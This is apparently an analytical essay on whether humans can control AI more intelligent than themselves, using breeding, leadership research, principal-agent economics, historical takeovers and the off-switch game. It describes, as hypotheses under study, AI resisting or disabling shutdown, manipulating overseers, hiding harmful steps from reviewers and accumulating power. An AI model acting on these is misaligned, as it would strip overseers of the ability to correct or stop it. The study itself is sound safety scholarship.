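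Both sides argue from human beings, but they disagree about which human motive an AI's concern for us would resemble. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to care about kindness roughly as much as people care about genetic fitness, and to replace it with some hollow substitute when it can. Their critics expect it to care about people more as parents care about their children, which would be much safer. The critics have a point, because people are a familiar part of what an AI learns about, as children are for parents, while genetic fitness is an abstraction that biologists worked out only in the twentieth century. But selection also produced motives other than parental love, and nobody knows how to make sure that training produces that one.

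### Breeders as makers

Nobody was checking the results of natural selection, so we can't infer from them how well a maker who did check would do. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* points out that animal breeders are closer to AI developers, because they choose both the animals' surroundings and the traits to reward. Dogs have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and seeing a human face triggers a release of oxytocin in them. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Yet the essay doesn't assume that a superintelligent dog would be safe, since such a dog might prefer to replace us with ideal owners who played with it all day.

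Breeders have also produced behaviour they didn't want. They had long chosen laying hens by how many eggs each bird produced, which can favour hens that bully their cage-mates. In 1996 the geneticist William Muir reported keeping related hens together and selecting whole families by how well they did as a group. This largely got rid of the violence. Between the second and fourth generations, deaths fell from 68% a year to under 9% and the hens laid more eggs, so selecting for eggs had not required violence.

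Muir's hens support Belrose and Pope more than Yudkowsky and Soares, since Muir saw that the selection pressure was producing the wrong result and changed the pressure. But he was far more intelligent than his hens, and they could not conceal the deaths from him.

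## Rulers, employers and abler subordinates

Muir was far more intelligent than the hens he bred, but people also control people cleverer than themselves. Many bosses employ someone who would outscore them on an intelligence test, and their staff mostly do as they are asked anyway. This is the most common reply to Hinton's remark.

LeCun, now executive chairman of AMI Labs (*Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika, 2026), wrote that most people "have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves", according to Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*. He gave the example of political, business and military leaders, whose staff are often smarter than they are, and asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines.

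He also argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, that AI never needed to evolve and so has no survival instinct that would drive it to dominate. According to Turing Post's *AI taking over the world*, the essay holds that intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't supply them, and that the desire to dominate correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports his view that the urge to dominate varies from person to person, and that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss.

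These two claims weaken each other. *AI, domination, and moral character* quotes LeCun's example from the Financial Times, Albert Einstein, who would have been a good candidate for ruler if the smartest people wanted to dominate. Einstein showed how little he wanted power in 1952, when he declined the mostly ceremonial presidency of Israel. But if very clever people seldom seek power, rulers have seldom had to defend it against them. The fact that Einstein never ruled the world is therefore poor evidence that rulers could have stopped him, just as the fact that ants don't rule us is poor evidence for Hinton's claim.

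The lack of an instinct to dominate is also not enough to establish the claim about motives, because control is useful for almost any goal. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* observes that even among animals, dominant behaviour is often a way of getting mates or food.

### Who ends up in charge

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples from 96 sources to measure how closely the two are related. They found a correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.27 when they corrected for range restriction, which arises because many of the people in such studies have already passed some kind of selection and so differ less in intelligence than people in general. If both traits follow a bell curve, the probability that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people also ranks higher on leadership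 is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the correlation. For 0.27 this gives about 59%. In the other 41% of pairs the less intelligent person ranks higher, so LeCun is right that the link is loose. It may be looser still, because the correlation was stronger when researchers used other people's impressions of a leader's intelligence than when they used written tests. People may simply assume that whoever is in charge must be clever.

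Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) had better data on one country, Sweden, in *Who Becomes a Politician?* Nearly all Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 took a cognitive test at 18 or 19, when the army assessed them for military service. Dal Bó and colleagues matched their scores with the records of everyone who had stood for office. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average man scored 5.1, candidates who failed to win a council seat 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. The average member of parliament was 0.84 standard deviations above the population mean, ahead of about four men in five. Politicians also scored markedly higher than their brothers, so family background doesn't fully explain the difference.

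But politicians scored lower than several professions they regulate. A separate comparison of occupations gives slightly lower figures for politicians and also includes a leadership score. Army psychologists based the score on an interview about traits such as social maturity and emotional stability.

| | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
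| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |

Swedish doctors obey laws passed by a less intelligent parliament, which is a counterexample to the 2015 wording of Hinton's remark. The gap is one point on this scale, or about eight IQ points, and is far too small to test the later wording, "much smarter".

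The economists' high cognitive scores and low leadership scores suggest that getting and using power takes abilities that a written test misses. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* similarly argues that "the physicists are not running the world", and that training AI systems to be very good at tasks such as coding does not necessarily make them good at gaining power. This is a fair point about a system that is superhuman only at science and programming, but it is weaker for a superintelligence, because building a coalition and judging whom to trust are intellectual work too. The essay grants that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives.

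### Leaders who are too clever for their group

Some research suggests that people actively prefer leaders who are not too far above them. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a model of why this might be. A leader has to be understood, and he also has to avoid being shown up by somebody cleverer. Simonton assumed that people can follow someone up to about one standard deviation more intelligent than themselves. Let *z* be the leader's distance above the group's average, in standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) the share of the group below him. The share who are below him but can still follow him is Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1), and the share who can outdo him is 1 − Φ(*z*). His influence is the difference:

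2Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1) − 1

Setting the slope to zero gives *z* = 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.2. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, the best leader is about 18 points above the group's average. Someone three standard deviations above it would have almost no abler rivals, but only about 2% of the group could understand him.

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested this on 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About eight people, including subordinates, colleagues and the manager's boss, rated each manager's leadership. A subset of 171 managers took a twelve-minute intelligence test. Antonakis and colleagues guessed that the people these managers led had an average IQ of about 106, so they expected ratings to peak at 124. Ratings peaked at about 120, close enough to be consistent with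 the theory, and by about 128 higher intelligence was associated with lower ratings. If the scores followed a bell curve, only around ten of the 171 managers scored that high, so the evidence for the decline comes from very few people.

The ratings also measure how managers come across, not how well they do the job. Antonakis and colleagues cite research finding that more brilliant American presidents performed better in office but had been elected by the narrowest margins.

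If this pattern extended to machines, people might be reluctant to follow a superintelligence because they couldn't understand it, which would be some protection against handing over power voluntarily. But the model assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say, because simplifying would seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. If they could simplify without giving offence, more intelligence would always help. Chatbots already explain the same thing in different words to a child and to a specialist, and few people seem to take offence.

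### Slavery and political oppression

A letter to the Guardian gave slavery and political oppression as counterexamples to Hinton's remark. The goals of the people being controlled clearly conflict with their controllers' goals, so these cases are better tests of control than an office where most people are content to do the work.

Nobody has shown that slave owners were more intelligent than the people they enslaved. If the two groups were equally intelligent on average and owners acquired people more or less at random, the enslaved person was more intelligent than the owner in about half of all cases. Hinton's critics would then have millions of examples of a less intelligent person controlling a more intelligent one, sometimes for a lifetime.

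Slave owners relied on whips, patrols, the law and the threat of selling a person's children. They also tried to keep enslaved people ignorant, and several Southern states made it a crime to teach them to read. Frederick Douglass, who became one of the most famous writers and orators in America, was born into slavery in Maryland around 1818 and sent as a boy to serve in Sophia Auld's household in Baltimore. He recalled that she began teaching him to read, but her husband stopped her because reading would "forever unfit him to be a slave". Douglass learned anyway, partly from white boys in the street, and escaped in 1838 dressed as a sailor and carrying another man's papers.

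The men who made those laws evidently believed their control depended on keeping knowledge from the people they controlled. AI developers instead give their systems as much human knowledge as they can and work to make them more capable, because a system that couldn't read would be no use to them.

Dictators have had to control experts without keeping them ignorant, and the Soviet atomic bomb project shows one way to do it. Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his security apparatus, in charge of the project in 1945. That November the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa soon lost his posts, but the other physicists built the bomb and tested it in 1949. Beria could have them arrested, which surely motivated them. Soviet spies had also obtained the American design, so he could check what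 his physicists told him against it, which most managers ignorant of their experts' field can't do.

There will be no stolen plans to check a superintelligence's work against, so people who use one to solve problems they can't solve themselves will have to judge its answers some other way.

### Pay, competition, audit, law and force

Most people who depend on experts can't spy on them or imprison them. Economists study their position as a relationship between a principal, who delegates work, and an agent, who does the work and knows more about it. For example, a patient is a principal and her dentist is an agent. She can't see everything the dentist does, and she wouldn't know how to judge it if she could.

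Principals can protect themselves in several ways. They can tie pay to results, as when a client pays a lawyer only if the case succeeds, but this works only if they can recognise success. They can get a second opinion, which helps as long as the two experts don't collude. They can also use audits, which work because checking is often easier than doing. An inspector can find bad wiring much faster than an electrician can rewire the house. Courts back up all of these protections because they can fine a dishonest expert, and police can arrest one who ignores the court.

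How much protection this provides depends on the numbers. Suppose that a builder can gain £100 by fitting cheaper pipes than the customer paid for. Let *G* be his gain, *p* the chance that somebody finds out, and *F* the penalty he then pays. If he cares only about the average outcome, cheating is not worth his while when

*p* × *F* > *G*

A penalty of £1,000 deters the builder only if the chance of detection is more than 10%. If a more skilful builder hides the pipes so well that the chance falls to 4%, the penalty must exceed £2,500 to deter him. If he also controls the inspectors or the judge, the chance that he pays is zero and no penalty is large enough.

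If the builder has only £1,000 to lose, the customer could make up the difference by offering him a job worth more than £1,500 above his next best option, since he would lose the job too if she caught him. Economists call this extra income an agency rent. The agent earns it because the principal can't see everything he does, and the better he is at hiding what he does, the more the principal has to pay to keep him honest.

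Repetition helps the principal catch a dishonest agent. A builder who cheats on every job, with a 4% risk of being caught each time, has an even chance of being caught within 17 jobs. But this works only against small, repeated betrayals. If a single betrayal would gain the agent £1 million, the penalty needed to deter it at the same risk of detection is more than £25 million, and the agent may never need to cheat again.

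These safeguards work imperfectly even when the gap in ability is small. Felix Gottschalk and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich, and more than a quarter recommended treatment. The dentists were trained professionals in a competitive market, subject to courts and licensing boards. The patient knew less about teeth than they did but was presumably no less intelligent. Some of the dentists may have made honest mistakes, but following their advice would still have meant unnecessary treatment.

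Patients still come out ahead by having dentists, of course. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that the same will be true of AI.

### Hanson's hopeful reading

Hanson was replying to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described two ways people might gradually lose control. In one, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or fewer reported crimes, while what people really want is neglected because it is harder to measure. In the other, systems that seek influence come to dominate the institutions that use them, until people can no longer recover from a widespread failure.

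In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson answers that economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. They have found many other things that make agents harder to control, including hidden actions, noisy results, a lack of alternative agents and coordination among agents. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, whom Hanson calls "infinitely smart", and still produce only modest losses. As agents become more capable, he expects the losses to grow roughly in line with the benefits, so that the people they work for end up better off. He suspects, for example, that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage the kingdom would be better off with abler ones.

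England had such a king in Edward V, who was twelve when he inherited the throne in April 1483. His uncle Richard, an experienced soldier and administrator, became his protector, executed several of the men who might have stopped him, and took the crown within three months. Edward and his younger brother disappeared in the Tower of London. France did better with Cardinal Mazarin, who was chief minister for most of Louis XIV's childhood. Mazarin made himself enormously rich, which is a form of agency rent, but Louis was still king when the cardinal died in 1661. Hanson's claim is about averages, so two cases can't settle it, but they do suggest that the minister's ability matters less than whether anyone else can stop him.

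Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, makes this objection in general terms in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He writes that agents betray their principals "when they can get away with it", so Hanson's argument depends on institutions or rivals that can detect and punish an AI's abuses. In the builder's case, Hanson's optimism is justified only if *p* doesn't fall too far and the builder doesn't control the courts.

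Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and consulted economists who work on these models. They concluded that the existing research neither refutes Christiano nor does much to support him. Hanson had taken Christiano to be predicting enormous agency rents, but Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he wasn't. He said ordinary rents would be enough, with the harm coming later, once AI systems had used them to build up enough wealth and influence to shape the future. Economists' models estimate how much an agent can extract, but don't cover what the agent does with it.

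This could happen without anybody being cheated badly. Suppose that AI systems own 1% of all wealth, that their share grows by 10% a year because they reinvest nearly everything, and that people's wealth grows by 3%. After 70 years, people are about eight times as rich, and the AI systems own half of everything. Someone who cares only about human living standards would call this a success, but someone who wants people to decide what happens next would not.

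Carlier and Davidson also found that the models rarely consider agents more intelligent than their principals. This seems to me the weak point in Hanson's case, because the principal in a typical model reasons just as well as the "infinitely smart" agent. She also knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one he chooses, so the model excludes agents who think of something that has never occurred to her. Some economists do study principals who are unaware of some of the agent's options, but those Carlier and Davidson consulted thought the conclusions of these models followed too directly from the assumptions to be very informative. Hanson replied that the conclusions of supply and demand also follow directly from the assumptions, and people find that model useful.

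He also objected that they had overstated his position, which was only that people who think AI will be radically different from other agents have to argue for it. That is reasonable, but a large gap in intelligence is a difference the research has hardly examined, so the lack of findings about it is not evidence of safety.

Another assumption in most of the models is that somebody can enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson suggest that if people couldn't enforce agreements with AI systems, they would soon notice and stop using them. A commenter on their post doubted this, with good reason. The customer with the hidden pipes keeps using the builder because she doesn't know that anything is wrong. Another commenter thought enforcement was irrelevant, since people will instruct AI systems by building in their motives rather than by signing contracts. If that works, the agent has no wish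 to cheat and the builder's calculations no longer apply. But people then rely on alignment for protection, and the research on dishonest agents adds little.

Even an honest agent needs to know what the principal meant. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the goals that people give an AI to contracts that can't cover every situation. Human employees fill the gaps with common sense and shared norms. A removal man told to carry a box across the room will walk round a vase in his way, although nobody mentioned it. Greater intelligence should help an agent work out what the principal wanted, which is useful to the principal provided that the agent cares.

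### The Mamluks

In thirteenth-century Egypt, agents did gain control of enforcement. Muslim rulers had for centuries bought boys from outside their lands and trained them as soldiers, known as Mamluks. The boys had no local relatives and depended on the master who raised them, so rulers trusted them more than their nobles. The Mamluks are one of the few human cases in which the controlling party also shaped the character of those it controlled, as AI developers hope to do.

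Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought Mamluks in large numbers, mostly Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea. They seem to have served him loyally until he died in November 1249, while a French crusade was invading Egypt. The Mamluks helped defeat it a few months later. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne and began giving the best posts to his own followers. In May 1250 a group of Mamluks killed him. Within three months one of their commanders, Aybak, was sultan, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

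There is no reason to think the Mamluks were more intelligent than the family they overthrew. They won because they were the army, and Turanshah had no other force strong enough to use against them. Their training had made them loyal to al-Salih and to one another, but not to his heir. That loyalty held in every situation that arose while al-Salih was alive and failed after his death, in a situation their training had not prepared them for.

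Rulers have sometimes recovered from this position. The janissaries, an Ottoman corps that also began with enslaved boys, deposed several sultans and murdered one, Osman II, in 1622. Two centuries later Mahmud II built up a loyal artillery force, and in 1826 he turned its guns on the janissaries' barracks and abolished the corps. He needed a rival force that the janissaries could neither defeat nor win over. People who hope to use some AI systems to restrain others need the same thing, which may be hard to find if all the systems are copies of one model.

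### Cortés

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec empire had millions of subjects, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, was larger than almost any city in Spain. Two years later the city was in ruins and the empire had fallen. People who worry about AI often cite the conquest as an example of a tiny group taking over a large society.

The Spaniards' horses, guns and steel swords were not enough to defeat the Aztecs. When the people of Tenochtitlan rose against them in the summer of 1520, hundreds died fleeing the city at night. The rest survived because the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, took them in. Smallpox then reached the city and killed a large part of its population, including Cuitláhuac, the new emperor. When Cortés came back to besiege it in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of native allies, who did much of the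 fighting. He could negotiate with these allies largely because of Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Nahuatl and Maya.

Nobody has good evidence that Spaniards were more intelligent than Aztecs, and what we know about human populations makes it very unlikely that they were by any margin that mattered. The conquest therefore can't support the claim that greater intelligence brings control, but it does show that a takeover doesn't require greater intelligence. A small force can win if it has some unfamiliar advantages and arrives in a society that is already divided. Smallpox helped the Spaniards by luck, since they didn't understand how it spread, but an AI system with a good knowledge of biology wouldn't have to rely on luck.

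The Tlaxcalans' part in this is perhaps the most worrying for people. They treated Cortés as a useful ally against their Aztec neighbours, and they got what they wanted, the end of Aztec power. The Spaniards granted them some privileges afterwards, but they and their descendants lived under Spanish rule for three hundred years. Governments and companies that see a powerful AI mainly as an advantage over their rivals could make the same bargain.

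### Near-equals

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that among people "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others. He thought people even more equal in mental ability than in strength. A genius has to sleep, can be in only one place at a time and needs other people to carry out his plans. A few dozen ordinary people who agree to stop him will usually succeed. This is a large part of why parliaments can govern doctors and Beria could govern physicists, and it depends on the gap in intelligence being small.

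IQ can't describe a larger gap, because an IQ score only places someone among other people. An ordinary adult and the cleverest person alive belong to the same species, have much the same brain and learn in much the same way. LeCun's examples all come from within that human range. They refute the claim that even a slight advantage in intelligence brings control, but Hinton no longer puts it that way.

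Threats also work on people because people are mortal and fear pain, prison and the loss of their families. Death also limits how long either a ruler or a subordinate can do harm. Kapitsa outlived Stalin and Beria and got his institute back in 1955. An able minister who seizes power will also grow old, and his successors may be less able. A machine can be copied, so a threat to destroy one copy may not deter it, and if it did gain control, people could not expect to outlive it.

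## A machine with an off switch

A ruler could dismiss or imprison an able minister he feared, and people who fear a machine hope they can simply switch it off. In a 1951 radio talk that Russell quotes, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that even then we should feel "greatly humbled".

An off switch is the simplest kind of control, because it stops the machine whatever the machine is trying to do. It gives a less intelligent operator a large advantage, since a single press ends the contest. The operator can still lose if they don't press the switch when they should, or if the machine puts it out of their reach.

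### Prediction, checking and persuasion

To press the switch in time, the person has to know that the machine is about to do harm, which is hard to predict if the machine is more intelligent than she is. Russell compares switching off a superintelligence to beating AlphaGo by "putting stones on the right squares". AlphaGo is a program that defeated the world's best players of the board game Go. Anyone who could predict its move in every position could play those moves herself and would be as good as AlphaGo. A weaker player therefore can't predict a stronger one in detail, although she can predict that she will lose. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo made a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake, and it went on to win.

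Go players know which moves are legal, but outside a game nobody has a complete list of what a machine might do. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting design used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Although the search had no intelligence, an engineer listing the unintended solutions it might find would probably have missed this one.

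People can sometimes control a machine they can't predict. Few people can predict a modern chess program's moves, but it can only choose chess moves, and anyone can close the program. Prediction matters when a machine can act in many ways and people have to block the harmful ones in advance.

The person could also check the machine's work before she lets it proceed, but some work is much harder to check than an electrician's wiring. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a way to tamper with a compiler, the program that turns readable code into code a computer can run. The compiler would add a secret entrance to another program and also copy the trick into later versions of itself. Somebody could read the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong.

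A reviewer may not have time to check every step of a long piece of work. If one of a thousand steps is harmful and she checks a hundred at random, she has a 10% chance of finding it. Her chances are worse if the machine can predict which steps she usually skips and puts the harmful one among them. Experiments have begun to measure how well weaker judges do in practice.

The machine might also talk her out of pressing the switch. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton gave this warning at a conference in May 2023. Even if AI systems can't pull levers themselves, he said, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". He expected them to learn manipulation from novels and Machiavelli, and thought we wouldn't realise what was going on.

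Persuasion is the hardest of these problems to guard against, because it affects the judgement of the person who decides whether to press the switch. A guard who ignores everything the machine tells him is safe from manipulation, but he will also ignore a true warning that pressing the switch now would cut off power to a hospital. If he listens, he has to tell good arguments from bad ones on a subject the machine understands better. Russell also describes a slower influence, in which a machine built to satisfy people's preferences gradually changes those preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

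Developers can take precautions, such as having a machine stop every night and restart only if two people agree. The machine would then have to keep misleading both of them. But the two people would know no more about its work than one person would.

A machine also needs some reason to outwit people. Chess programs plan far better than we do within their game, yet none has tried to stop anyone from closing it.

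### Staying on as a subgoal

Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a machine would have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and somebody switches it off on one trip in 20. If it always succeeds when left on, it delivers the coffee 95% of the time. If it disables the switch first, but spills 1% of the cups as a result, it delivers 99%. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch even though it puts no value on its own existence, because it can't fetch the coffee when it is off.

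Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012. He argued that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists the usual examples: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, and gaining resources, information and intelligence. He notes that many or all of them could count as forms of power.

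Hinton uses the same reasoning to predict that AI agents will soon seek to stay alive and gain control. He told the 2023 conference that AI lacks the built-in motives people have, such as finding food and staying alive. He worried that somebody would give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, which he said some versions of ChatGPT already had.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove part of this mathematically. In a simplified version of their argument, a machine can bring about any one of ten lasting outcomes, one of which is being switched off. We know nothing about its goals, so we shuffle the values it places on the ten outcomes at random. Being off ranks highest in one shuffle in ten, and in the other nine the machine does better by staying on. Their theorems are more general, and imply that for most ways of assigning values, a machine does at least as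 well by keeping more options open. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such machines would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

### Would it pursue power to the point of catastrophe?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind claim much more than they establish. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

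1. Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Many of them are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own, with catastrophic results.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The second claim doesn't imply the third either, since most people want some money and influence but very few want to rule the world.

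He also objects to counting possible goals. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that a machine can never leave and where it does nothing except count sheep. If the network is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most machines would tend to go there, so designers could easily remove the danger. A sensible machine would presumably see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same and ignore how many there are. But then we can't predict what a machine will do from the number of states, and the original argument fails too.

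Training doesn't assign a machine's values at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to swap the two numbers on paper doesn't mean he could easily have grown up to prefer robbery.

I think these objections are right about the theorem, but Thorstad's evidence that AI systems have decent values is weaker. Russell imagines a superintelligence that gives every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. Its answer shows that it understands why the plan is wrong, but is much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would behave if it could carry out the plan. As Soares described, a system can understand what is right without caring about it.

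Tarsney answers an earlier version of the criticism, which Thorstad published in 2024 as *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He also answers Gallow, who thinks in *Instrumental Convergence?* that some convergent goals exist but doubts that power is one of them. Tarsney draws an agent's goals at random and concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth". But he proves that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power unless we know what it wants. For example, whether a newspaper or a steelworks gives its owner more power depends on whether he wants to win an election or build ships. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal.

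This fits Soares's comparison with squirrels, since a machine's good behaviour while it has little power is weaker evidence than we would like of what it would do if it could take over. Edward V's uncle Richard served the previous king loyally for years before taking the throne from Edward.

Thorstad's values stop him from robbing banks. Alignment researchers are trying to settle whether an AI system will have comparable values, so his criticism leaves the outcome open. But it does show that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue that the system will have bad values, and can't infer this from the usefulness of power.

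The criticism also weakens the argument from extinction more than it weakens Hinton's remark about control. A machine doesn't have to want to rule anybody for people to lose control of it; it only has to keep them from switching it off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) also addresses the weaker claim that a machine would resist shutdown. He replies that a machine might also care about people's wishes, so it might not resist even if staying on would be useful to it. He adds that catastrophe would greatly hinder many goals, which gives a machine some reason to accept shutdown if it is about to cause one. This reason applies only if the machine realises what it is about to do.

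### The off-switch game

If a machine's reason to resist comes from its goals, designers might choose goals that give it a reason not to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, looked for such goals in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot's only goal is to do what is good for a particular person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can carry out a planned action at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to switch it off or let it go ahead.

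A simple version with invented numbers shows how the robot decides. The action is worth +10 to the person with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and being off is worth 0. She knows whether the action is good for her, but makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. If the robot acts alone, it expects to gain her

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1)

If it waits, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so it expects

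10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*)

As long as *p* is at least 0.5, acting is at least as good as switching itself off, so the robot only has to choose between acting and waiting. It does better to wait when *p* − *e* is greater than 2*p* − 1, which means

*e* < 1 − *p*

| Chance that the action is good (*p*) | Acting alone | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting, if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
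|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 | 50% |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

If the person never errs, the robot always does at least as well by waiting for her decision, and strictly better unless it is already certain whether the action is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the robot might have. The robot leaves the switch alone because her decision gives it information about whether the action is good or bad for her. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only half as much as acting alone, and the robot would have no reason to preserve its switch.

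People make mistakes, and the more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it tolerates. A robot that is 60% confident waits for a person who is wrong up to 40% of the time, but at 95% it waits only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Hinton compares a supervised superintelligence to an adult supervised by a five-year-old, which is almost the same situation.

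A better-informed machine therefore has less reason to defer to a fallible person, even if its only aim is to serve her. This is a more precise version of Hinton's worry, and it doesn't require hostility or conflicting final goals.

In the game, however, the robot's disobedience is good for the person as long as its confidence is justified. If it is 95% sure that its action will be good for her, and she errs 10% of the time, she gets 9 on average when it ignores her and 8.5 when it waits. But if the robot is overconfident, believing the chance is 95% when it is really 60%, it still ignores her, and she gets 2 on average instead of 5.

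The result also depends on the stakes. Suppose a bad action would leave the person worse off by 1,000 rather than 10. A robot that is 99.9% sure of a good result will then wait as long as she errs less than about 9% of the time. With equal stakes, it would wait only if she erred less than 0.1% of the time. A machine could therefore be very confident in general and still defer to people whenever disaster was possible, provided it recognised those occasions. Her error rate can also change, since a machine that understands a question better may be able to explain it better.

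Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too certain has less reason to let people switch it off, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which is a problem for machines that do many kinds of work.

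The game covers one decision, one person and a switch that works. It assumes that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. In one example, she wants a program to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the program suits the old version or the new one. Running new code on the old system crashes the computer, which has a payoff of −5. Suppose, using invented figures for the other cases, that old code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and −2 on the new one, while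 new code has a payoff of 6 on the new system. All four combinations are equally likely.

If the machine always waits, she can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to stop it on the old system and allow it on the new one, which gives her 1 on average. But if the machine runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, she knows the code is new whenever it waits. She can then answer correctly, and the average rises to 1.75. So even a helpful machine working for a perfectly rational person may do best by not always deferring.

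### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell sees the game as a small example of how engineers should build AI in general. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective as well as it can. He considers this a mistake, because people can't specify what they want completely and correctly. He wants machines to pursue human preferences while being uncertain what these are, and to learn about them from what people choose, order, permit and leave undone. Such a machine would have a reason to accept being switched off, and would avoid disturbing things whose value to people it didn't know.

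Russell acknowledges several unsolved problems. People often act against their preferences, and a machine that assumed they didn't would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. Different people's preferences also conflict, and preferences change over time. Russell also doubts that anyone could stop a malicious builder from leaving out the safeguards.

Ryan Carey raised a different problem. A shutdown button is for emergencies in which everything else has failed, but in Russell's scheme the button works only if the machine's uncertainty is correctly designed. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, demonstrates this with a machine that has a bug. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical name for games in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences it has to learn.)

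The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is as uncertain as its designers intended, but both possibilities look better than the safe action, so nothing the person tells it can change its choice. The bug and the bad outcome occur together 5% of the time, and the loss of 50 each time lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the machine.

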